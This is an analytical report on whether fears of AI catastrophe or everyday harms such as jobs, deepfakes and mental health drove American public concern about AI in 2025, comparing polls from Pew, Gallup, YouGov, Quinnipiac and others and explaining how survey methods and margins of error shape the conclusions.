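# Whether catastrophic or everyday worries drove public concern about AI in 2025

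## What is in dispute, and how do polls measure concern about AI?

Polling on artificial intelligence (AI) is fairly new. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, has asked since 2021 how people feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) updates that series. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2025 many other pollsters were asking about AI too. Most accounts of 2025 hold that the public grew more worried, but they disagree about why, and some of the data raise doubts about whether worry grew.

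In one account, public concern about AI was driven by warnings about superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has offered a version of this account. According to Raw Story's *Industry giants panicking as opposition to AI intensifies with unprecedented speed*, he blamed "doomers" (a dismissive word for people who warn that AI may destroy humanity), social-media anger and negative coverage for undermining public support.

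A competing account attributes public concern to everyday worries about jobs, children, relationships and energy. In *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data*, a compilation of American surveys, Alberto traces the backlash to diffuse anxieties about energy, water, jobs, utility bills, corporate power and the speed of change. He concedes that nobody has mapped the causes. He also puts most of the blame on the AI industry's own messaging, which he says has included predictions of lost jobs and worries about a commercial race going wrong. So even on this account, some of the alarm may have come from the companies' own catastrophic warnings.

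Another dispute is whether concern rose much at all. Trackers, which are surveys that repeat the same question over time, do not all agree about 2025, and Echelon Insights, an American polling firm, reported that voters had grown more hopeful and excited. By contrast, To Vima quotes Gregory Ferenstein, who ran a poll with researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, as doubting that he had ever seen anything intensify so quickly. But he was speaking of a backlash in which data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, play a large part. Opposition to data centres can change at a different rate from concern about AI itself.

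If warnings about superintelligence drove most of the growth in public concern about AI, fear of extinction or of uncontrollable machines should have grown at least as fast as other fears, and people should mention it without prompting. If everyday troubles drove it, the growth should appear in worries about jobs, children or bills. Testing this requires distinguishing carefully between the two kinds of worry and considering what a poll can measure.

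### Catastrophic and everyday concern

Catastrophic concern is worry that AI could cause human extinction, escape human control or help people cause mass casualties, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. Everyday concern is worry about harms in ordinary life, such as lost jobs, harm to children, weaker relationships, deepfakes (realistic but fake images, audio or video of real people) and higher energy bills.

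Some worries about AI, such as mass unemployment, blur the line between everyday and catastrophic. A lost job is an everyday harm, but someone who expects most work to vanish, with lasting unemployment and unrest, fears a breakdown of society, even if nobody dies and AI stays under human control. *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), a study by the polling firm Civiqs of why Americans consider AI unsafe, puts fears of massive job loss and social disruption in the same category as complaints that AI is taking work from artists.

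Loss of human control over decisions is even harder to place. Kennedy and colleagues have a category for worries about people's ability to control AI, and they illustrate it with an answer from a man who thinks society will be too slow to regulate the technology. His worry is at least as much about lawmakers as about AI itself. Civiqs' analysts separated "lack of control and regulation" from "AI becoming autonomous/Terminator scenario", so they could have put his answer in the first category. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), drawing on conversations with governors, groups surveillance, fakery, loss of control and "tech ruling us" under one heading, "the creep factor".

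People can make public fear of rogue AI look common or rare by choosing to count all these answers or only the Terminator ones. It is safer to use the stricter reading, which treats a worry about control as catastrophic only when it concerns AI acting beyond human authority, not when it is a wish for better rules or more say over one's own apps. Campaigners can blur the line further by bundling, or presenting extinction warnings together with everyday grievances in one campaign or coalition. People who support such a campaign may be responding to either concern.

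### What each kind of question can show

Pew has long used a balance question, in which respondents say whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The question quickly shows which way opinion leans, and repeating it can show whether the lean has changed. It cannot show why people lean that way or separate growing fear from fading enthusiasm, since either one will move a person from "equally" to "more concerned". The phrase "daily life" also probably steers people towards thinking about chatbots and deepfakes rather than extinction.

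Scales that run from good to bad have a related weakness. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of preferences about regulation, includes a scale from 1 (AI is always an opportunity for society) to 7 (AI is always a risk). A respondent who expects enormous benefits and enormous dangers will score near the middle, as will someone who expects little of either. Kennedy and colleagues avoid this by asking people to rate risks and benefits separately.

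With a worry rating, the pollster names one harm and people say how concerned they are about it, typically from "extremely" down to "not at all". This is the most direct way to compare specific fears, provided that the pollster uses the same scale for all of them in the same survey. But respondents don't have to choose between harms, so a person can be "very concerned" about every item on the list, including items they had never thought about before the survey. The reported level of concern also depends heavily on whether it includes only the "very concerned" or the "somewhat concerned" as well.

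Agree/disagree statements call for more suspicion because of acquiescence, the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever statement they are shown. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* also has a typical one, on whether "AI requires regulation". Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide to questionnaire design, notes that less educated and less informed respondents are more prone to acquiescence, and recommends offering a choice between two opposing statements instead. Another remedy is to give a random half of the sample the statement and the other half its opposite. If, in an invented example, 60% of one half agreed that AI will escape human control and 55% of the other half agreed that it will not, the two figures would add up to more than 100%, so some of the agreement would be due to acquiescence. The problem is likely to be worse on subjects that most people have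 not thought much about, such as superintelligence.

Even without acquiescence, agree/disagree items measure stated agreement, which is the share of people who endorse a claim or policy when a pollster puts it to them. That share can depend on what the question leaves out. In January 2003, Pew found that 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties". A question about banning or delaying some form of AI may likewise find more support if it mentions no downsides.

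Rankings force people to choose between issues, so they help measure issue salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Unprompted mentions and votes are also evidence of salience. Many people may say they agree with a concern about AI even when its salience is low. Salience also matters for mobilisation, which means getting people to act on an opinion, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. But a ranking gives only relative positions, so AI can fall down the list in a year when worry about it grew if worry about prices grew faster. The same limit applies to MaxDiff, a test in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling message from a small set. Its scores show only how the messages compare with each other, so the top message may still persuade hardly anyone if the others are weak.

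Finally, respondents answer an open-ended question in their own words, with no list of options. Removing the list can change the results greatly. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew gave one group of voters a list of five issues and asked which had mattered most to them, and 58% chose the economy. Among voters who had no list, 35% named the economy, and 43% gave an answer that was not among the five. Open-ended questions therefore better show what is on people's minds. They are less useful for measuring how many people hold a given fear, because someone who mentions cheating in schools may also worry about extinction and not think to add it.

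They also depend on how analysts sort the answers. Civiqs assigned each person to the single concern they expressed most strongly. Kennedy and colleagues allowed several concerns per person, and asked only people who had rated the risks as high to explain why. Percentages from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable, even where the category names look alike. Earlier questions also affect answers, as people who have just answered items about AI and jobs are more likely to write about jobs.

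### Who answers

Pew and Gallup use probability panels, recruited by random sampling. Pew mails invitations to randomly selected home addresses and asks for the adult with the next birthday, so nearly every adult in the country has some chance of selection. YouGov uses an opt-in panel of volunteers. PBS's *Your guide to understanding polls*, citing Pew, warns that people who select themselves may not resemble the wider population. This could matter more than usual in polls about AI, since people who volunteer for online surveys may well be more comfortable with the technology than people who do not.

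Pollsters try to correct such gaps by weighting, which means counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. Weighting cannot fix careless answers. *Survey quality and acquiescence bias* re-examined a puzzling result from earlier research and concluded that inattentive and fraudulent respondents on a low-quality panel had produced it, and that attention checks did not fully solve the problem.

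Probability panels also have a weakness, because many people refuse to join them. In Pew's June 2025 survey on AI, 88% of the panellists it invited took part, but the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since dropped out. Random recruitment is still the better starting point for estimating how many people hold a view. The two kinds of panel differ less in how well they measure change, because a bias that stays constant between waves largely cancels out.

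### Telling change from noise

Polls can measure change in opinion only by repeating the same question in the same format and position. According to Good Authority, the CES, a large American election survey, stopped letting people tick all the immigration policies they supported and made them answer yes or no to each. Support for more border patrols rose from 46% in 2017 to 67% in 2019. Some of that rise may have been real, but a reader who did not know about the new format would have reported a huge shift in opinion. Earlier questions can also affect answers. In December 2008, Pew found 88% of Americans dissatisfied with the state of the country when the question followed one about President George W. Bush, and 78% when it did not.

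Two polls by different firms, with different wording, are weak evidence of a trend. Surveys like the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked a probability panel the same core questions in February–March and again in June–July, are more useful.

Even a perfectly repeated question will give slightly different results each time, because each poll reaches a different sample. Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, describe the margin of error as the "wiggle room" within which the true answer likely falls. A comparison of two polls has wiggle room on both sides. If a share *p*₁ of *n*₁ people gave some answer in the first poll, and *p*₂ of *n*₂ people gave it in the second, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a gap due to chance alone) is

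$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives the margin of error for the change, at the usual 95% level of confidence.

In an invented example, two polls, a year apart, each interview 600 people, and the share worried about AI rises from 46% to 50%. Each poll has a margin of error of 4 points. The standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points, so a change must exceed about 5.7 points, or 1.96 times the standard error, to be statistically significant at the 95% level. The 4-point rise could easily be chance, but a rise from 46% to 52% would be just large enough to be significant. Poynter, a journalism institute, teaches a shortcut that gives nearly the same answer: a difference of more than 1.5 times the margin of error of both polls, here 6 points, is almost always significant.

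A change often has to be larger than this to be significant. Weighting adds to the uncertainty, an increase that statisticians call the design effect. In an example from Langer Research's online calculator, *MOE*, weighting makes a sample of 1,000 people only as precise as an unweighted sample of 667, and raises its margin of error from 3.1 to 3.8 points. Subgroups have larger margins because they contain fewer people. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives a margin of about 8 points for a group of 160 people within a larger poll, so a change between two such groups has to reach about 11 points. Net scores, such as the share concerned minus the share excited, can swing up to twice as much as either share alone. But several polls in a row that move slightly in the same direction can be good evidence of a trend even if no single change is significant.

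These calculations cover only sampling error, not errors caused by badly worded questions. Strictly, they apply only to probability samples. Pollsters also publish margins of error for opt-in panels, but those margins assume that weighted volunteers behave like a random sample.

### Who pays for the poll

Whoever commissions a poll can influence its wording, the order of its questions, the answer options and whether the results are published. A group that wants strict rules for AI has reason to describe the danger and leave out the drawbacks of the rules, and a company that wants to build AI has the opposite incentive. Either can also commission twenty questions and publicise only the five most helpful results. This is harder to detect than a slanted question because each published figure may be accurate.

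Polls on AI come from many interested parties. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports polling by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI labs. Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, ran the survey behind *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Pollsters can also have a commercial interest. Civiqs, which specializes in tracking attitudes to AI, describes that work as critical to bringing the technology into line with what people want. Pew takes no policy positions, and its main funder is its parent, The Pew Charitable Trusts.

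A sponsor with a point of view can still do careful work. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life, compared its new figures on attitudes to AI with its own from 2024 but cautioned readers against making too much of the comparison. With any sponsored poll, it helps to see the full questionnaire in the order people answered it, and to check whether a pollster with no stake in the matter gets a similar result from a similar question.

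## Did public concern about AI rise during 2025?

Public concern about AI rose during 2025 on some measures and stayed level on others. It stayed level in Pew's series, which goes back furthest. In June 2025, 50% of Americans told Pew that the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, compared with 51% in August 2024. The only big jump in the series was from 38% in December 2022 to 52% at the start of August 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

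That jump may explain some of the claims about 2025. Kennedy and colleagues compared the 2025 figure with the 37% of 2021, and McClain and Park (2026) did the same with the 2026 figure in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Both comparisons are accurate, but anyone who sees only the two endpoints could easily assume that concern kept rising throughout, when the whole rise had happened by August 2023.

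Four other pollsters have repeated a general question about AI. Gallup, working with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good. The share answering "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in May 2025 (Gallup, 2025), then rose to 39% (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). In YouGov's polls, the share expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in late June 2025 (YouGov, 2025). It was 49% in January 2026 (YouGov, *Acceptability of AI Uses*, 2026) and 46% around the start of April (YouGov, *AI*, 2026).

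The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to 55% in its 2026 poll of the same name. Quinnipiac's pollsters phone randomly chosen numbers.

| Tracker | Question | Sample | Share giving the negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Whether the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both | Probability panel; 5,023 people in 2025, 3,488 in 2026 | 37% (1–7 Nov 2021), 38% (12–18 Dec 2022), 52% (31 Jul–6 Aug 2023), 51% (12–18 Aug 2024), 50% (9–15 Jun 2025), 52% (22–28 Jun 2026) |
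| Gallup | Whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both | Probability panel; 3,007 people in 2025 | 40% (2023), 31% (5–12 May 2025), 39% (2026) |
| YouGov | Whether "the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society will be" very or somewhat positive, very or somewhat negative, or neither | Opt-in panel; about 1,100 people per poll | 34% (Dec 2024), 40% (Mar 2025), 41% (23–25 Apr 2025), 47% (27–30 Jun 2025), 49% (8–10 Jan 2026), 46% (31 Mar–2 Apr 2026) |
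| Rethink Priorities | How much people worry about AI's impact on their lives and on society | About 5,600 people, weighted to match US adults | 44% worried at least "a fair amount" (Feb–Apr 2025), little changed from Jul–Sep 2024 |
| Quinnipiac University | Whether, in "your day-to-day life", AI will "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" | Random phone numbers; 1,562 people in 2025, 1,397 in 2026 | 44% (3–7 Apr 2025), 55% (19–23 Mar 2026) |

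### Which changes are too large to be chance?

The significance test also works with published margins of error. Pew's were 1.6 points in 2025 and 1.8 points in 2026, which makes the margin for the change

$$\sqrt{1.6^2 + 1.8^2} \approx 2.4$$

so its two-point rise between those years could be chance. The same test gives these results for the other changes:

| Change | Points | Points needed for significance |
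|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 to June 2025 | −1 | about 2.4 |
| Pew, June 2025 to June 2026 | +2 | 2.4 |
| Gallup, 2023 to May 2025 | −9 | about 3.5 |
| Gallup, May 2025 to 2026 | +8 | about 3.5 |
| YouGov, December 2024 to June 2025 | +13 | about 5.7 |
| YouGov, June 2025 to April 2026 | −1 | about 5.7 |
| Quinnipiac, April 2025 to March 2026 | +11 | about 4.5 |

The approximate thresholds for Pew and YouGov are based on the assumption that polls with no available margin of error were about as precise as neighbouring polls. Those for Gallup are based on an assumed sample of about 3,000 respondents each year and a generous allowance for weighting. Quinnipiac's 2025 margin of error left out the effect of weighting, so its threshold is based on the assumption that weighting widened the margin as much as in 2026. None of the results is close enough to its threshold for these assumptions to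 matter much.

YouGov's 13-point rise is the best evidence that the public mood worsened in 2025, and is far too big to be sampling error. But the change was less smooth than the negative figures suggest. The share expecting positive effects was 36% in YouGov's *AI Uses* (2025), from April, then 26% in June, 32% in YouGov's August poll, 26% in January 2026 and 31% in April 2026. Opinion is unlikely to have swung back and forth like that, so the June and January samples were probably somewhat gloomier than the others.

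In the August poll, 48% chose a positive or neutral answer. Between 6% and 11% of people were unsure in the polls around it, so roughly 41% to 46% probably expected negative effects in August. A cautious estimate is that this share rose from about 40% in the spring of 2025 to the mid-40s by summer and then stayed there. The rise would be larger if measured from December 2024, but that figure comes from a single poll of volunteers.

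The rise in Quinnipiac's polling is also much larger than chance would be likely to produce. Some of it came from people forming an opinion, since the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% in the trend tables from Quinnipiac University (2026). Among people who gave an opinion, the share expecting more harm still rose significantly, from 54% to 62%.

Pew also found that the share of Americans who wanted more control over AI in their own lives rose from 55% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, while the share who were unsure fell from 26% to 21%. The share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 40% to 47%. So people were paying more attention to AI and forming opinions about it, even though the balance between concern and excitement hardly moved.

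Worry about AI grew modestly between 2023 and early 2025, but barely at all after July–September 2024, according to Rethink Priorities' surveys. Rethink Priorities estimated the chance that a randomly chosen respondent in early 2025 was more worried than a randomly chosen respondent from an earlier survey, with 0.5 meaning no change. The estimate was 0.59 compared with April 2023, 0.57 compared with June 2023, and 0.51 (uncertainty range 0.50 to 0.52) compared with July–September 2024. Rethink Priorities thought worry might be levelling off, and planned to check with another survey later in 2025.

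Changes in Pew's method probably did not hide a substantial rise in concern. The 2021 survey used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave examples of what they do, but the 2022 survey used the current wording and got almost the same result. Pew also began interviewing some panellists by phone after June 2024, but only 181 of the 5,023 people in the June 2025 survey answered that way, too few to cancel out a substantial rise among everyone else.

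### Why do the trackers disagree?

YouGov's respondents are volunteers, but that is not enough reason to dismiss the rise it found. Gallup and Quinnipiac both found large increases by 2026 using random samples, although Pew, which also uses random samples, did not. Results also differed by question within YouGov's own panel. Between March 2025 and about a year later, the share who picked "concerned" from a list of feelings about advances in AI stayed at 47%, while the share expecting negative effects on society rose from 40% to 46% and the share who felt sceptical fell from 44% to 38%. The two six-point changes are at the edge of statistical significance, but differences between panels cannot explain why "concerned" stayed the same while expectations worsened.

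Survey dates may explain part of the gap between YouGov and Gallup. Gallup finished interviewing on 12 May 2025, so it would have missed any worsening between then and YouGov's poll in late June. The dates don't explain Pew's result well, because its June 2025 survey ended only 12 days before YouGov's began. Pew's previous survey was in August 2024, so the two Pew surveys span almost all of YouGov's rise. Pew could have missed that rise only if concern dipped in autumn 2024 and then recovered, which is possible given YouGov's low reading in December 2024.

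Poll results may also differ because some questions ask about society and others about a person's own life. People are consistently gloomier about society. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 46% expected AI to have negative effects on society, but only 28% expected negative effects on their own lives. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found in October 2025 that 48.6% of Americans saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, and 34.7% saw it as that risky for the average American. In a November 2025 Fox News poll, 50% of voters called AI a good thing in day-to-day life and 37% called it good for society (Balara, 2025, *How do voters feel about AI?*).

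Pew's question used the phrase "in daily life", so the survey might have missed a rise in fears for society. Quinnipiac's results count against this, since it also asked about day-to-day life and the answers became much more negative.

Middle options affect the level of concern a poll finds. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 57% chose that answer in 2025. Quinnipiac offers no middle option, which probably helps explain why its "more harm" figure is so much higher. But a middle option does not always draw people away from the negative answer. In a March 2026 poll with *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) let people say that AI's effects on society would be equally positive and negative. Although 27% did so, 47% still expected mostly or entirely negative effects, about the same as on YouGov's usual question. Only 16% expected mostly or entirely positive effects,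 compared with 26% in January and 31% in April that year on the usual question. The answer labels also differed, so this is not a clean test, but it suggests that many people who choose the middle would otherwise have given a positive answer.

Some changes in a question's wording can affect the answers more than others. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), 44% of Americans said AI's effects so far had been negative, close to the share who expected negative effects in the future. But when YouGov asked people in mid-August 2025 to weigh AI's benefits for society against its drawbacks, 36% said the drawbacks were greater, well below the 47% who had expected negative effects in June, and 19% did not know.

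The most promising explanation for the differences between the polls is that some questions asked how people feel about AI, while others asked whether it does or will do harm. Answers about feelings (Pew's balance of concern and excitement, YouGov's "concerned" and Rethink Priorities' worry scale) barely changed over the periods that cover 2025. Answers about harm, from YouGov, Gallup and Quinnipiac, changed a lot, though Gallup's measure fell before it rose. Perhaps most people inclined to feel uneasy about AI already did by the end of 2023, and have since been deciding what they think it will do. Pew's question also cannot register extra worry in someone already more concerned than excited. YouGov's data support this explanation best because its panel answered both kinds of question. Still, the pattern is based on only six questions, and such patterns are easy to find after seeing the results.

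### Young adults became more concerned

Pew's flat total conceals a large rise among young adults and a fall among people in late middle age. McClain and Park give the share in each age group who were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

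Concern among adults under 30 rose by eight points in each of the last two years. An eight-point change is statistically significant if each survey has the equivalent of at least 300 young respondents after weighting, and Pew's samples are probably big enough for that. The combined 16-point rise from 2024 to 2026 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The share of young adults who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

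Gallup's figures for the same age group are similar. The share of adults under 30 who say AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Gallup attributed the overall fall between 2023 and 2025 to older Americans, whose concern was also easing in Pew's surveys. Gallup's and Pew's results by age therefore conflict less than their totals do. In both, young adults had become more negative by 2025 and older people less so, and in Gallup's surveys the older group's shift was large enough to pull the total down.

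Young adults have mostly caught up with older adults in their concern about AI. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 35% of Generation Z (people born from 1997 to 2008) were very concerned about AI, compared with 39% of baby boomers (born from 1946 to 1964). Young adults' pessimism may be mostly about the future. In YouGov's January 2026 poll, 56% of adults under 30 expected AI to have negative effects on society. When another YouGov poll a few weeks later asked about the effects so far, 40% of that age group called them negative, slightly below the average for all adults. Both figures come from subgroups of a few hundred people, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a 16-point gap.

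### Parties, incomes and users

Republicans had been more concerned about AI than Democrats since 2021, but the parties converged in 2025. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI (2026)* reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in Pew's June 2025 survey. These figures cover nearly everyone because they include independents who lean towards a party. Since the national total barely changed from 2024, Republicans' concern most likely fell while Democrats' rose.

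The parties may still differ in how strongly they feel. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 49% of Democrats were very concerned about AI, compared with 28% of Republicans, although large majorities of both were at least somewhat concerned. The gap was small on YouGov's January 2026 forecast question, where 48% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans expected negative effects on society, as did 54% of independents.

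Views of AI differed more by income than by party in Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll. In households earning less than $50,000 a year, 59% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 30% in households earning more than $200,000. Use of AI also matters. YouGov found in June 2025 that 51% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected positive effects on society and 27% expected negative ones.

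If regular users are more positive about AI, wider use should have improved average opinion, other things being equal. Between Quinnipiac's two polls, the share of Americans who had researched topics with AI rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who said they never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. Opinion still got worse, so either some users soured on AI or the remaining non-users became much more negative. Young adults' views suggest that familiarity is not enough to win people over. McClain and Park note that most young adults use chatbots, but a separate Pew Research Center (2026) report on chatbots and smart devices found that more of them expected AI to have a negative impact on society than a positive one.

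### Other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. *Americans Lead the World in AI Anxiety, Pew Study Shows* (Jungco, 2025) reported Pew's survey of 25 countries, in which a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited. Concern was highest in the United States, where about half of adults were mainly concerned, and in Italy. Only 16% of South Koreans and 19% of Indians were mainly concerned. YouGov found that people in English-speaking Western countries were more negative about AI than western Europeans. These surveys compare countries at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether concern outside the United States rose in 2025.

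### Was 2026 the larger shift?

The large increases that Gallup and Quinnipiac found came from 2026 surveys, but much of the change could have happened in 2025. About nine of the eleven months between Quinnipiac's polls fell in 2025. Gallup's previous reading was from May 2025, and the news site Semafor reported its new one in late July 2026. If YouGov is right that expectations worsened between April and June 2025 and then held steady, Gallup and Quinnipiac may have detected the same change months later. The increase among young adults in Pew's 2026 survey also happened sometime after June 2025.

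More polling from autumn 2025 would help to settle whether concern rose during the year. The Wisconsin and Fox News surveys come from those months, but they measured only opinion at the time, not change over the year. YouGov's January 2026 reading was two points above its June 2025 one, well within the margin of error, which is weak evidence against another big shift late in the year.

Concern therefore rose in 2025 among young adults, and the share of Americans who expect AI to do harm probably rose too. The share who feel more concerned than excited did not rise, and was about the same in June 2026 as in August 2023. Gallup's series is the only one whose largest recent rise clearly appears in the 2026 reading, and the survey dates do not show how much of that rise came after 2025.

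## Which particular worries grew, and which did not?

Several worries about AI grew stronger between spring 2025 and spring 2026 but mostly did not spread to more people, though concern about human extinction did. Worry about losing jobs did not grow, although more Americans expected job losses.

Most of the evidence comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked about 15 possible harms from AI and, in separate questions, about extinction and work. The findings therefore depend heavily on a single panel of volunteers.

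### Extinction and everyday worries on the same scale

In June 2025, 43% of Americans were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race, up from 37% in March, according to YouGov. Four everyday worries rose five points each over the same period: growing dependency on technology (45% to 50%), loss of human creativity and drive (44% to 49%), deepfakes (58% to 63%) and less face-to-face contact (41% to 46%).

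The share of people who were very concerned about extinction rose from 14% to 16%, less than half as much as the share who were very concerned about each of the four everyday worries. Fear of extinction appears to have grown slightly faster than the everyday worries only if its figures also include people who were "somewhat" concerned. YouGov's article gives no such combined figures for the everyday worries in June.

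Few of these changes are statistically significant. With a margin of error of about 4 points in each poll, a share near 50% has to change by about 5.6 points to be significant, and a share near 15% by about 4. The six-point rise in overall concern about extinction is just large enough. The two-point rise in strong concern about it is not, and each of the five-point rises falls slightly short. YouGov also highlighted four worries from a long list, presumably because they had risen most, and the largest of many changes are often partly due to chance.

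A later poll makes it less likely that these rises were due to chance. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, the share who were very concerned was 49% for dependency, 50% for creativity, 63% for deepfakes and 47% for face-to-face contact. All four were within a point of their June 2025 levels, whereas chance rises would probably have faded. Pooling the two later polls lowers the threshold to about 5 points, and all four rises are close to it or just above it. The rises would still be misleading if people in the March 2025 sample were unusually unconcerned, but there is no sign of that, since YouGov's April 2025 poll found almost the same share expecting AI to harm society.

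Concern about extinction also grew. In April 2026, 45% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned, up eight points from March 2025 and above the threshold of about 5.4 points for a significant change. The share who were not very or not at all concerned fell from 49% to 38%. Most of the increase in concern had happened by June 2025.

The order of the questions may have exaggerated the rise in worry about extinction. In YouGov's published questionnaire for April 2026, the extinction question came straight after one about whether to trust military leaders or AI systems with decisions about deadly force. In March 2025, it followed a question about people losing work to AI. Someone who has just thought about machines deciding whom to kill may well take extinction more seriously. However, YouGov left dozens of questions out of both published versions, so others may have come between the ones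 shown.

### Stronger worry, but few new worriers

The full results for March 2025 and April 2026 allow a comparison of every item on both cuts:

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned, 2025 | Very concerned, 2026 | Change | Very or somewhat, 2025 | Very or somewhat, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less human oversight in decision-making | 47% | 57% | +10 | 79% | 80% | +1 |
| Worse mental health problems | 33% | 43% | +10 | 65% | 72% | +7 |
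| More powerful surveillance states | 46% | 52% | +6 | 76% | 75% | −1 |
| Less human creativity and drive | 44% | 50% | +6 | 78% | 78% | 0 |
| Less face-to-face contact | 41% | 47% | +6 | 76% | 78% | +2 |
| Misleading deepfakes | 58% | 63% | +5 | 85% | 81% | −4 |
| Manipulation of human behaviour | 48% | 53% | +5 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Political propaganda | 52% | 56% | +4 | 77% | 74% | −3 |
| Dependency on technology | 45% | 49% | +4 | 80% | 77% | −3 |
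| End of the human race | 14% | 18% | +4 | 37% | 45% | +8 |
| Power concentrated in technology companies | 43% | 46% | +3 | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| Harmful weapons | 42% | 44% | +2 | 70% | 72% | +2 |
| Reinforced societal biases | 35% | 37% | +2 | 64% | 65% | +1 |
| Erosion of privacy | 53% | 54% | +1 | 83% | 81% | −2 |
| Criminal activity | 40% | 39% | −1 | 72% | 69% | −3 |
| Replacement of human jobs | 48% | 45% | −3 | 77% | 76% | −1 |

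In 2026 YouGov showed each person a random 10 of the 15 listed harms (everything in the table except extinction), so only about 730 people rated each one. With samples that small, a change in a percentage near 50% has to reach about 6 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. Only the rises in strong concern about human oversight and mental health clearly exceed that. The rises for surveillance, creativity and face-to-face contact are right around the threshold.

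Testing 15 items also makes it more likely that at least one change will look significant by chance. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted 5% risk of such a false alarm by the number of tests. Here it raises the threshold to about 9 points, which the two ten-point rises still exceed.

Across the 15 harms, the share who were very concerned rose by an average of four points, while the share who were somewhat concerned fell by about as much. The strongest answer also grew on YouGov's general question about AI's effects on society. Between March 2025 and April 2026, the share expecting very negative effects rose from 17% to 24%, while the share expecting somewhat negative effects went from 23% to 22%.

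These polls interviewed different people each time, so they cannot show whether individuals moved from "somewhat" to "very". A survey that reinterviews the same people could show such changes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reinterviewed 1,241 of its 1,330 original respondents, but both rounds took place in 2026, so they cannot show how individuals' answers changed during 2025.

The shorter list may also have affected the answers. The March 2025 questionnaire has no note about showing people only part of the list, so respondents apparently rated all 15 harms. Some may have grown tired and defaulted to "somewhat concerned", which would make strong concern look lower in 2025 than it was.

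### Did fear of extinction grow faster than other fears?

Concern about extinction increased the most in the combined columns, but it also had the most room to grow. By contrast, only 7% of Americans said in March 2025 that they were not concerned about deepfakes, so the share who were concerned could not rise much.

Odds offer a fairer comparison. The odds of holding a view are the share of people who hold it divided by the share who do not, and they can keep growing even when a share is already high. For strong concern about extinction, the odds in 2026 divided by the odds in 2025 are

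$$\frac{0.18/0.82}{0.14/0.86} \approx 1.35$$

Fear of extinction rose by about 35%. Worry about the 15 listed harms rose by about 19% on average, with increases of about 53% for mental health, 49% for human oversight, 23% for deepfakes and 9% for harmful weapons. Fear of extinction may therefore have grown faster than the typical worry, but the gap between 35% and 19% is well within sampling error.

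Belief in superhuman AI, by contrast, fell. The share of Americans who thought AI was already more intelligent than people, or very likely would be, dropped significantly, from 38% in March 2025 to 30% in April 2026. Including those who thought it somewhat likely, the share fell from 60% to 54%. This makes it less likely that warnings about superintelligence caused the rise in extinction fear, because belief in superhuman AI should then have grown too, or at least not shrunk. The two results are still compatible, since people can imagine AI ending humanity in other ways, such as through a mistake with nuclear weapons.

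### Jobs

The results on jobs depend on whose jobs the pollster asked about:

| Measure | Before 2025 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers concerned about AI costing them their job, hours or pay (YouGov) | 34% (Aug 2024) | 35% (Jun) | 36% (Apr) |
| Workers expecting fewer jobs in their own industry (YouGov) | 48% (Aug 2024) | 31% (Jun) | 41% (Apr) |
| Adults very concerned about the replacement of human jobs (YouGov) | | 48% (Mar) | 45% (Apr) |
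| Adults expecting fewer US jobs over the next 10 years (Gallup) | 75% | 73% (May) | 79% |
| Adults expecting fewer jobs over the next 20 years (Pew) | 64% (2024) | | 71% (Jun) |

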